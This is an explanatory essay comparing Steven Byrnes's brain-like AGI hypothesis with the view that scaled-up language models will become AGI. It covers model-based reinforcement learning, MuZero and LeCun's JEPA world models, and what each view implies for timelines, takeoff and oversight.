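# Brain-like AGI or scaled-up language models: what each would mean for AI timelines and safety

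## Two expectations about how general AI will be built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could plan and carry out almost any intellectual project a person can. Researchers disagree about what kind of program it will be. Most forecasts take the scaling view, which is that large language models (LLMs) will become AGI with more computing, more data and steady refinement. LLMs are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A minority expects AGI to need a different basic design. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works largely from neuroscience, has written the fullest account of one such design. He calls it brain-like AGI, meaning a program that learns and plans by the same main principles as the human brain.

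The size of the minority depends on who is counted. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence. (Alignment means getting an AI system to want what its designers or users intend; superintelligence is AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.) His earlier *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) describes both opinions as mainstream in the wider field of AI. Neither claim is based on a survey.

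### What a large language model is

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017.

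Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run the network over an enormous amount of human-written text and, at each token, adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This is imitation learning, because the network learns to produce what people produced in the same context. It learns more than grammar and facts. A freshly pretrained network may well continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, an example Byrnes uses in the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) to show that prediction alone yields something like goals.

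The next stage is fine-tuning, which applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Before fine-tuning, the model might have continued a question with a list of further questions; afterward, it answers the question. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from a program that checks the result, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Developers call the second method RL from verifiable rewards.

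The scaling view relies on a regularity in the first of these stages, which is that a pretrained network's error at guessing the next token falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing to train it. A commenter in the same discussion says the part of the error that training can remove is roughly proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing. Ten times the computing leaves $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$ of that error, a cut of about 11%, and a hundred times leaves about 0.79. Progress is therefore dependable but expensive, and a developer can estimate a large model's error before paying to train it.

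The curve doesn't show which tasks a model will be able to do at a given error. It is also specific to a particular design. Byrnes points out that in the 2020 "Scaling Laws" paper, transformers and an older type of network called the LSTM follow different curves. He therefore sets today's curves aside when he thinks about a learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet, though the difference doesn't show what curve such an algorithm would follow.

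### Reinforcement learning in a small maze

RL is much older than LLMs, and the brain-like view gives it a far larger role than the LLM view does. In a simple example of RL, the agent is a simulated mouse in a maze. At the first junction it has two possible actions, left and right. Left leads to a crumb, for which the programmer has set a reward of 1. Right leads through an empty passage to a piece of cheese, which has a reward of 10.

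At first the mouse turns at random. When it finds the cheese, the learning rule raises its estimate of how good the spot just before the cheese is. On later runs, the estimate for the passage rises too, and then the estimate for turning right at the junction. These estimates are called values. The empty passage gives a reward of 0, but its value rises to near 10 because it leads to the cheese. Once the values are about right, the mouse turns right every time and ignores the crumb.

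The programmer writes the reward function, and the agent learns the value function from the rewards it receives. If the programmer had mistakenly set the reward for the crumb to 100, the mouse would have become just as skilled at getting to the crumb.

Suppose someone blocks the right-hand passage and the mouse can see the barrier. An agent that has only its learned values will walk up to the barrier several times before its estimate of the value of turning right drops. A model-based RL agent has a world model, which is a learned internal model that predicts what happens next, including the results of the agent's own actions. It can predict that turning right won't lead to cheese and go left at once.

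The RL that developers apply to LLMs loosely fits the same scheme. The model is the agent, the tokens are its actions, and it receives a reward when a checker passes the finished answer. However, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading RL researchers, note in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that training on human feedback avoided the need for learned value functions, a component of older RL methods, by using human judges instead.

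### What "brain-like" means, and what it leaves out

In the latest revision of his introductory series, described in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes defines brain-like AGI as an AGI algorithm that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. He thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that researchers have not yet invented. In his view, the cortex learns a world model more or less from scratch, while older structures beneath it, the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the reward function, in which, for example, pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

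Brain-like AGI, as Byrnes uses the term, differs from several better-known ideas that sound similar. Whole brain emulation would scan a particular person's brain and reproduce it in software, including its memories. A brain-like AGI would begin with no memories and might have drives that no human has, since its programmers would write the reward function. Evolutionary search would breed huge numbers of candidate programs until an intelligent one appeared, whereas Byrnes has in mind people writing the learning algorithm themselves. Spiking neural networks copy the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal to one another. Byrnes cares about similarity in what the whole system computes rather than in its components, and he expects ordinary chips to be able to run such a system.

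Brain-like AGI would still be machine learning. Programmers would write a learning algorithm, start it from random settings and train it, producing a large learned model with unlabeled contents. Byrnes accepts the description "a different flavor of ML" but objects to "just a different flavor of ML".

Byrnes believes that such an algorithm exists mainly because the human brain is an example. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to alter it after the human line split from the chimpanzees'. Yet people with that same design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. This is a good argument that a fairly compact learning algorithm can reach general intelligence, but it doesn't show that LLMs can't reach it too. Byrnes gives readers only part of his case against LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says that they will never scale to superintelligence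 and that he will not defend the claim there. In the 2023 post he explained that he was holding back partly because, if his ideas about what powerful AI requires are right, publishing them could bring it closer.

### What counts as general

Part of the disagreement is about what general AI must be able to do. Byrnes thinks admirers of LLMs focus too much on exam questions. He proposes instead the task of writing a business plan, founding a company, and growing it over some years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human help. In the 2026 revision he judges that LLMs fall "wildly, comically short" of this. They can do many of the pieces, but people have to keep stepping in to assign the next piece and keep the project on course.

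The test would be an odd threshold, because hardly any individual human could pass it and an AI would need years to show that it had. Byrnes answers the first point by counting groups. Companies of humans do this without outside help, and he considers a group of cooperating AGIs to be an AGI too. He does not want a threshold, and says he has never found it useful to decide exactly where AGI begins. He uses the example of a company to show how much more an AI could do than answer hard questions.

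Other writers describe different goals. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was until recently chief AI scientist at Meta, dislikes the term AGI and talks about human-level intelligence instead. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports a speech in which he said that humans are "extremely specialised" and only seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to grasp. Silver and Sutton write about superhuman agents. With such different goals in use, two people can agree on everything an AI system does and still disagree on whether AGI has arrived.

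### Who expects what

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander lays out the ancestry of LLMs as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, networks of several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long written reasoning in 2024. The tree helps place the different camps by where they expect AGI, if it needs something new, to branch off from the line that leads to LLMs.

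The purest believers in scaling do not think there is a separate branch. More commonly, people expect LLMs to gain whatever they turn out to lack, such as a better memory, and still be recognisably LLMs. Byrnes complains that people in this group readily admit the algorithms might change when asked, but answer every other question about the future as if they would not. Alexander's defence of extrapolation does not require LLMs to reach general AI. If scaling stalls, he argues, the big laboratories will spend a few months trying existing alternatives, and the winner will inherit their data centres and continue at the old pace. This argument works if the successor needs computing power on the scale that LLMs do, but it is weaker for the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects, which would need very little.

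Silver and Sutton expect AI development to depart from the current approach soon. They think imitation of human data is running out as a source of progress, and that the next gains will come from data an agent generates by acting. The agent would learn from streams of experience lasting years, with rewards measured in the world, such as exam results or resting heart rate. Their favourite precedent is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. They believe today's technology is a sufficient foundation, and they accept that an LLM could do some of the agent's thinking. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company pursuing this programme, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026).

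LeCun goes back further, keeping deep learning but giving up next-word prediction as the foundation. In its place he wants a world model trained on video and other sensory data. Such a model would take the present state of the world and an imagined action and predict the state that follows, as he explained in a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build one. He would still keep LLMs as the layer that handles language, according to *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網.

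Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, expects a hybrid of deep learning and symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and symbols much as algebra does. Byrnes may expect the biggest departure from LLMs. The brain's networks are not "deep" in the engineering sense, and in 2023 he thought AGI would most likely not use deep networks at all. He added that this matters little for safety, because his worries are about model-based RL, whatever kind of network it uses.

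"LLMs will never be AGI" can mean different things. A reader of Byrnes's 2023 post distinguished three claims: that scaling up the current recipe will not be enough to produce AGI, that no transformer trained to predict language will become AGI, and that no transformer-based language model will, however people train it. Someone who expects LLMs to incorporate the missing parts can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

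### Where the two expectations part

By December 2026, LLMs were clearly good at some things. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that LeCun said in October that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics. His objection is that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old does without training. In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to his old post regretting the word "plateau". He wrote that chess programs get stronger with each release and show no sign of levelling off, but are not going to take over the world. LLMs might likewise improve without limit at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. The correction is fair, but it makes his view harder to test, and he concedes that he finds it tricky to predict from the supposed limit what LLMs will fail to do.

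People often object that if a much better design existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes replied in 2025 that some ideas are slow to arrive, such as wheels on suitcases, which could have come many years earlier. He grants that such cases are rare where the possible profits are extreme. Others tell him that LLMs will discover their own successor. Recent LLM results in mathematics, such as those on the unit distance conjecture, give that objection some weight. Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search only as other research software does. In the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he plays down the mathematical results because mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand them using concepts they already have.

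The two expectations lead to different answers to six practical questions. The right-hand column below gives Byrnes's answers, mostly from *Foom & Doom 1*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from limited usefulness to superintelligence.

| Question | If LLMs scale to AGI | If Byrnes is right |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Further scaling and refinement close the remaining gaps | Some important gaps never close |
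| Data and computing | Ever larger training runs in giant data centres | Perhaps one consumer gaming chip, even for training from scratch |
| Dates | Extrapolate from the progress of LLMs | They depend on when someone finds the algorithm |
| Takeoff | Long development; the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research | Perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research after the first impressive results |
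| Motives | Largely picked up from human text, then altered by RL | They grow out of a reward function that nobody yet knows how to write |
| Oversight | A handful of firms with data centres that governments can locate | Tens of thousands of groups able to train such a system |

LeCun is as dismissive of LLMs as Byrnes is, but he would fill in the right-hand column differently. He told the audience at Brown that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, and that the problem is almost certainly harder than they think. Byrnes sees an unsolved problem in the reward function, while LeCun wants systems that are "controllable and safe by design", as he put it in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

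## How an agent modelled on the brain would learn, plan and want things

Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns and a small part that trains it. In the second post of his series, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), he calls the large part the Learning Subsystem and says it makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. It includes the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back of the head. He thinks the signals these areas send out early in life are no more useful than random noise. The small part, the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It works from birth because the genome specifies its circuits.

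Byrnes thinks the genome gives the cortex a learning algorithm, a large-scale wiring diagram and settings such as how fast each region learns, and that experience supplies the rest. The cortex is therefore not a blank slate in his view. It resembles an untrained neural network, which has random weights and produces garbage, but whose designers have already decided how it will learn and how its layers connect. He offers this account of the cortex as a hypothesis and isn't sure how many neuroscientists would accept it, since few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

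### How a thought becomes an action

The cortex gets most of its knowledge by predicting upcoming sensory input. In the fourth post, *The short-term predictor*, Byrnes gives the example of opening a closet door and knowing at once that somebody has oiled the hinge. The person's cortex had wrongly predicted how the door would sound and feel, and the error changed its model. This is similar to the pretraining of an LLM, with sights, sounds and touch in place of text.

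However, an agent can't decide what to do by prediction alone. If I predict that I'll sing and then sing, my prediction was right, and the same is true of dancing. Neither action produces a prediction error, so a learner that only reduces its errors has no reason to prefer one to the other.

The preference has to come from the Steering Subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, the third post, Byrnes compares its circuits to the special-purpose rules in a company's tax software. One rule might be that when the body is short of food, the brainstem produces hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. Rules like this are the innate drives, and together they make up the reward function. A human brainstem might reward gaining status while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so two fairly similar learning algorithms end up with very different skills.

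The genome can't contain a rule about sweaters or debts, because nobody can know in advance which neurons in a person's cortex will represent them. Byrnes uses this to explain why the brainstem has crude senses of its own. A mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects an expanding dark blob overhead, usually a bird, and makes the mouse run. But that kind of circuit can't judge a plan to go upstairs and fetch a sweater.

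Byrnes fills the gap with Thought Assessors, of which there are perhaps hundreds or thousands. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as goosebumps, a sweet taste or the release of a stress hormone. Together they take whatever the person is thinking and produce a kind of scorecard. The innate circuits can use this scorecard because each entry has a fixed meaning, even though the thought could be about anything.

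Suppose a man is cold and thinks of putting on a sweater. The assessors, trained by his past experience with sweaters, predict warmth. The innate circuits combine these predictions with direct signals from the body to produce an overall signal of good or bad, which Byrnes calls valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and starts to control the muscles; if it is negative, the thought fades and the cortex produces another. People often compare options this way, thinking first of going to the gym, for example, and then of going to the café instead. Rats may do something similar. Byrnes cites recordings by Johnson and Redish (2007) from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, in which rats at a fork in a maze appeared to imagine one route and then the other.

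During the thirty seconds on the stairs, the man's innate circuits receive no signal of warmth, so they use the predicted value, which keeps him climbing. Once the sweater is on, real signals from his skin replace the prediction, and any difference between the two trains the assessor.

The agent would need more than a single score for good or bad. For example, an animal may learn to dislike a cue because an unpleasantly salty taste follows it, so its assessor for overall value gives the cue a low score. If the animal then becomes short of salt, another assessor still predicts the salty taste, and the innate circuits can respond to that prediction together with the shortage. They override the low score, and the animal wants the salt before it has had a chance to learn that salt is now good for it.

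### The rule for updating values

The assessor for overall value does the job that RL researchers give to the value function, as Byrnes explains in *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post. In textbook RL, a common way to train a value function is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate with the help of the next one:

$$\text{error} = \text{reward} + \gamma \times \text{value of next state} - \text{value of current state}$$

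The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The learner multiplies the error by a learning rate and adds the result to the current value.

Suppose the moment of pulling on the sweater has a value of 0.2. Warmth follows, with a reward of 1, and no further reward is expected, so the next value is 0. The error is $1 + 0 - 0.2 = 0.8$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value rises by 0.4, to 0.6. On the next cold evening the error is 0.4, and the value rises to 0.8.

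The stairs gain value too, although they are never warm. Suppose climbing them has a value of 0 after the first evening, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.6 - 0 = 0.54$, which raises the value of climbing to 0.27. In this way value spreads backward from the reward, as it did from the cheese in the maze.

The update rule spreads value back only one step per attempt, which seems far too slow for learning long plans. If each step lasted 0.3 seconds, a person would need to take about 10 million holidays before being able to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that a thought can last much longer than a step. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is in someone's mind on the bus and still there at the first bite, so a single lunch may be enough to attach a value to the idea. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on the cortex to form such long-lasting ideas, and the update rule doesn't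 explain how the cortex does so.

Many neuroscientists think the chemical dopamine carries the error term in this equation. However, dopamine can ramp up as an animal gets closer to a reward, which would make sense if it tracked value itself rather than the error. But Priestley and Akam (2026) point out that the value account is hard to reconcile with findings from many species in which dopamine behaves like a prediction error. So the link between brains and this sort of RL has decent experimental support. The Thought Assessors are more speculative, and Byrnes describes his whole account of motivation as his current belief, not as consensus.

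### MuZero, an existing program with many of the same parts

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model of its world and uses it to plan. Byrnes uses MuZero to illustrate how model-based RL behaves. According to DeepMind (2020), each program leading up to MuZero needed less prior knowledge than the one before, and MuZero learned without human games, specialist knowledge or the rules.

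Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build the model from three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns what the program has observed so far, such as a board position, into a list of numbers called the state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next state. The prediction function $f$ takes a state and gives a policy $p$ (a probability for each action) and a value $v$.

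To choose a move, MuZero uses these functions to grow a tree of imagined futures. Garibbo (2025), who proposes MuZero as a model of human planning, describes the search. Starting from the present state, MuZero moves down the tree by choosing actions with a high "upper confidence bound", a score that favours both moves that have looked good and moves MuZero has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, it applies $g$ to imagine one more action and $f$ to evaluate the result, then passes the new reward and value back up the path. It does this 800 times for each move in a board game and 50 times in Atari. The more often the search visited a first move, the more likely MuZero is to play it.

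Training uses saved games. The program takes a stretch of play, runs its model five steps forward along the actions it really took, and adjusts all three functions together. The predicted reward should match the reward that arrived, and the predicted policy should match the moves the search favoured. In Atari the target for the value is

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

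where each $u$ is a reward and $\nu$ is the value that the search estimated $n$ steps later. With $n = 1$, this is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, exactly as in the sweater example. In board games the target is simply the final result.

MuZero played Go slightly better than its predecessor AlphaZero, even though only AlphaZero had been given the rules. MuZero also beat the best previous Atari program in 42 of 57 games. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a similar network on Ms. Pac-Man without the model or search, it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. Extra planning during play helped less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 imagined steps, perhaps because MuZero's model was less accurate for Atari.

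Like the brain in Byrnes's model, MuZero has to learn to predict its rewards, because the real game doesn't score imagined moves, just as imagined injuries don't trigger pain receptors. Garibbo also sees a similarity in how MuZero combines quick, intuitive choices with slower deliberation.

MuZero and the brain differ in what their world models learn from. MuZero's state only needs to support predictions of reward, value and policy, so it can leave out everything else about the screen or board. Byrnes remarks in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that if its reward function always returned 0, MuZero would act at random forever. It would also have nothing worth modelling. On his account, a cortex cut off from all rewards would still build a detailed model of the world from its senses, but it would have no preferences about what to do.

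MuZero also plans in much more limited terms. Every branch of its search tree is a sequence of single moves, and the 2019 version predicts only one outcome for each move, leaving random outcomes to future work. In an earlier version of his introduction, Byrnes said he thought popular machine learning mostly or totally lacked the ability to form a thought like "I'm going to the store". Such a thought combines an immediate action with short- and long-term predictions and a flexible plan, within a model that also supports reasoning about causes, about what might have been and about one's own thinking. In a textbook RL problem, the reward depends on the state and the action, but Byrnes argues that in the brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

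These are descriptions of abilities, not a design. Byrnes says he would like people to stop working out the details of the cortex's learning algorithm until safety research has caught up. That position is coherent, but it leaves outsiders with little to test.

### The argument for a "simple(ish) core"

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that the missing piece is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that the human cortex has it. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and areas that handle vision, language and movement share this basic plan. Byrnes believes they all run more or less the same algorithm with different settings and inputs. Some older areas have only three layers, but there are smooth gradations between the two forms. He takes these gradations as a sign of one adjustable algorithm, because a program that sorts lists can't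 be turned into one that solves logic problems through a series of small, useful changes.

If every area runs the same algorithm, the difference between seeing and speaking has to come from what each area has learned, so Byrnes thinks anyone who accepts uniformity should also accept learning from scratch. Learning from scratch also makes the engineering problem smaller. A trained neural network is very complicated inside, but nobody designed the complications, and the procedure that trained it is short. He adds that a learning algorithm more or less has to be simple, because it has to rely on patterns that hold almost everywhere, such as the fact that things are made of other things. He can see how an algorithm like that might eventually arrive at quantum mechanics, but not how a collection of special tricks for life on the savannah would.

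The genome limits how much of the brain's wiring can be innate. It holds less than a gigabyte, while the cerebellum alone has about 50 billion granule cells, small neurons that mix their input signals in many combinations. Byrnes finds it hard to believe that so little code dictates all their connections. In genetically identical fruit flies, the corresponding cells connect differently from one fly to the next. Wiring that is random at this scale is useless until something downstream learns to use its output, so this is a strong argument that the cerebellum depends on learning. The argument is weaker for the cortex, because much of it has granule cells but not all.

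The genome is too small to specify all of a brain's detailed knowledge in advance, but that doesn't show that the brain's learning algorithm is simple. The limit of a gigabyte would still hold the text of about a thousand long books, and a learning algorithm that filled even one of them would be extremely hard to guess.

Byrnes's argument rests more on what people can do. There are eight billion copies of basically one brain design, he writes, and if one of them wants to take up industrial design, it can just figure it out. A person given the controls of an unfamiliar robot gets noticeably better within hours, without a research project to adapt their brain to the job. This is good evidence that a single algorithm can learn an enormous range of trades. It's less clear how much of this ability comes from the algorithm and how much from schools, books and colleagues, although Byrnes would reply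 that people invented those too.

### How much does the cortex start with?

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that evolution gave the mind specialised modules, and Byrnes expects them to reject his hypothesis. Other researchers describe evolution as a kind of pretraining that leaves the cortex with useful abilities from the start.

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who hold that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and acquires it slowly over the first year and beyond. They think researchers on early childhood have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. A reader of *The short-term predictor* brought up newborn opossums, which climb into the mother's pouch and find a teat after less than two weeks of gestation. On whether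 a brainstem could manage that alone, Byrnes pointed to a 1982 experiment by Carter and colleagues, who removed the cortex from infant rats and reported that the rats appeared to suckle normally.

That experiment is good evidence that a newborn rat can feed without a cortex. It doesn't show that the cortex starts out blank, because a region could be inactive at birth and still have an innate bias that appears later. Studies of older infants can't easily settle this, since by three months a baby has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

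The adult cortex isn't perfectly uniform either. Glasser and colleagues (2016) distinguished 180 areas in it. Byrnes accepts that the layout may be complicated, but thinks engineers could copy it from published neuroscience. He also thinks they wouldn't need all of it, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage. The reader who mentioned opossums suggested a compromise in which the genome presets a few connections, so a circuit starts with a crude skill and improves with practice. Byrnes would bet against this in humans, and thinks it would hardly matter because learning would still supply more than 99.99% of the information in the adult network.

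Counting information may be the wrong way to measure this, because a small innate bias can decide what a learner pays attention to, and so what it can learn. Byrnes allows for such biases in *Two subsystems*, where he says an AGI would need a drive for curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps another that drew its attention to people, language or technology. Without the second drive, it might go on finding patterns in the shapes of clouds forever.

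Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's two-part model a "remarkable synthesis" and takes this idea further. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many highly specific cost functions, or training targets, for different parts of the cortex. If so, the learning algorithm could be simple even though its training signals are complex, and someone who found the algorithm would still have to reconstruct many of those signals before it learned what a person learns.

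### Has machine learning already found the core?

Neuroscientists have published dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex compute. Byrnes takes this as a sign that something important remains undiscovered. He reasons that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a simulation that could do what the cortex does, and existing simulations are far too limited for that. But the theories would also conflict if the answer were too messy for any compact theory to capture, so the disagreement doesn't favour a simple core in particular.

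He replies that an idea can be hard to find without being complicated. His example in 2025 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. He says plenty of proofs took a lot of work to discover but look elegant in hindsight. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which he says stayed muddled for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework. These cases make it believable that a simple core could have gone unnoticed, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

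Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, offers a more direct challenge. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* quoted him as writing that machine learning models have already cracked many of the secrets of the cortex. The reader argued that we might not recognise a familiar algorithm in the brain. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works out from an error how much to change each weight in every layer. Neurons can't do this in the usual form, but they may do something equivalent that looks quite different under a microscope. The reader also noted that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but no better, which would make sense if they had all reached the same limit and further gains came mostly from scale. Someone else replied that the shared limit could equally be a flaw in the whole approach.

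To explain how one algorithm in the cortex could handle vision, language and movement, Byrnes points out that transformers can learn to produce text, images, music or commands for a robot. The comparison makes a uniform cortex easier to believe in, but it also gives Millidge some unintended support, because it means uniformity can't be what sets the cortex apart from a transformer.

Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, agrees with Byrnes that the cortex learns from scratch but seems closer to Millidge about the algorithm. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) requires any adequate theory to approximate a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm "known to scale to human-level intelligence", using well-established brain circuits. The first requirement presupposes that a suitable algorithm is already known. On that view, the open question is how neurons carry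 it out, and answering it might advance neuroscience a great deal without doing much for AI.

Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, who had built models of the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum), disagreed with Byrnes about what LLMs lack. Cortex and transformer both seemed to this reader to build a giant predictive model of the world, the cortex perhaps more efficiently. The reader thought LLMs were missing any equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex. If that is right, AGI might come from adding those structures to an LLM, and much of Byrnes's account of drives, assessors and values could be correct without the new learning algorithm he expects.

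## Learned world models and hierarchical planning in working systems

LeCun's design for an intelligent agent shares several parts with Byrnes's model of the brain, and LeCun's collaborators have built and tested some of them. The position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sets out the whole design, which has six modules. Perception estimates the present state of the world, and the world model predicts future states. The cost module gives each state a single number for the agent's discomfort, which LeCun calls energy. The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. Short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

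The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost never changes, while the critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). These correspond closely to Byrnes's innate drives and value function, with discomfort in place of reward. But Byrnes writes mostly about the drives and deliberately avoids the cortex's learning algorithm, while more than half the body of LeCun's paper is about the world model, according to *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, an analysis on an online forum.

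LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about RL. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) compared learning methods to a cake. The sponge is self-supervised learning, in which a program predicts part of its input from the rest and gets millions of bits from each sample. The icing is learning from human labels, which provides 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. The cherry is RL, which provides a few bits now and then. In later talks he advised researchers to plan with a world model and use RL only to correct the model or the critic when a plan turns out differently from the prediction. Byrnes agrees that prediction supplies most of an agent's knowledge, but in his account learning from reward plays a part in every decision.

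### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

LeCun wants the world model to be a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), a network that predicts a learned summary of the next observation instead of its pixels. A program that predicts every pixel of a video has to predict where each leaf on a tree will be. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives leaves and blades of grass as examples of detail that a JEPA can ignore while still predicting the path of a moving object.

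Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a particularly simple version. An encoder turns an image $o_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, the summary. A predictor takes the summary and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next summary. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the squared distance between the prediction and the real thing:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t) \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

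If the next summary is (3, 1) and the predictor outputs (2, 1), the loss is 1.

Because the program produces both sides of this comparison, the encoder and predictor could both output (0, 0) every time. The loss would be a perfect 0, but the summary would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. A program that predicts pixels can't collapse in this way, because it can't change the real pixels.

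Maes and colleagues prevent collapse with a second term in the loss, which penalises the program unless its summaries spread out like a bell curve in every direction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here $Z$ is a batch of summaries and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight, set to 0.1. The program checks how the summaries spread along 1,024 random directions. Identical summaries would form a single spike along every direction and get a large penalty. V-JEPA 2 instead uses a slowly updated copy of the encoder to produce the target summaries, and the loss can't adjust that copy directly. Maes and colleagues say theorists understand this older method poorly.

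Neither safeguard guarantees that the summary will contain what the agent needs. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA on videos of robot arms in many different rooms. The room was easy to predict because it stays the same from frame to frame, so the encoder recorded which room it was and left out the arm. The summaries were varied enough to avoid the penalty, but plans based on them scored zero. The researchers fixed this by adding a third term, which trained the program to infer what the arm had done between two successive summaries. This is a small example of the problem Byrnes raised with his AGI that studies clouds forever. A learner that only predicts may need something extra to focus it on the right things.

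### Planning as a search

Once it has a world model, the agent can plan by searching. LeCun (2023) describes both reasoning and planning as energy minimisation. In the JEPA systems built so far, a person supplies a picture of the goal, the encoder turns it into a summary $z_g$, and the planner looks for the actions that should bring the world closest to it after $H$ steps:

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

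A common method is to draw a few hundred random action sequences, run each through the predictor, keep the best ones and draw new sequences similar to those. After several rounds, the robot carries out the start of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again. Sequences are scored only by how far their predicted result is from the goal picture. These systems have no equivalent of pain or hunger and no critic, so they test LeCun's world model and actor but little else in his design.

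Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2's encoder, which has about a billion weights, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video that included the arm's movements. They used the system to control arms of the same type in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

The arm reached a target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. It picked up the cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of attempts, and did the same with the box in 65%. Octo, a network that learned by imitating human operators, succeeded at that last task in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. Each figure averages ten attempts in each laboratory.

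These are good results for so little robot data, but people did much of the planning. For the pick-and-place task, the researchers gave the system three pictures in order (object in the gripper, object near its destination, object in place) and a fixed number of steps for each. They also tried different camera positions until they found one that worked. In the tests for which they report the planner's settings, the planner looked only one step ahead.

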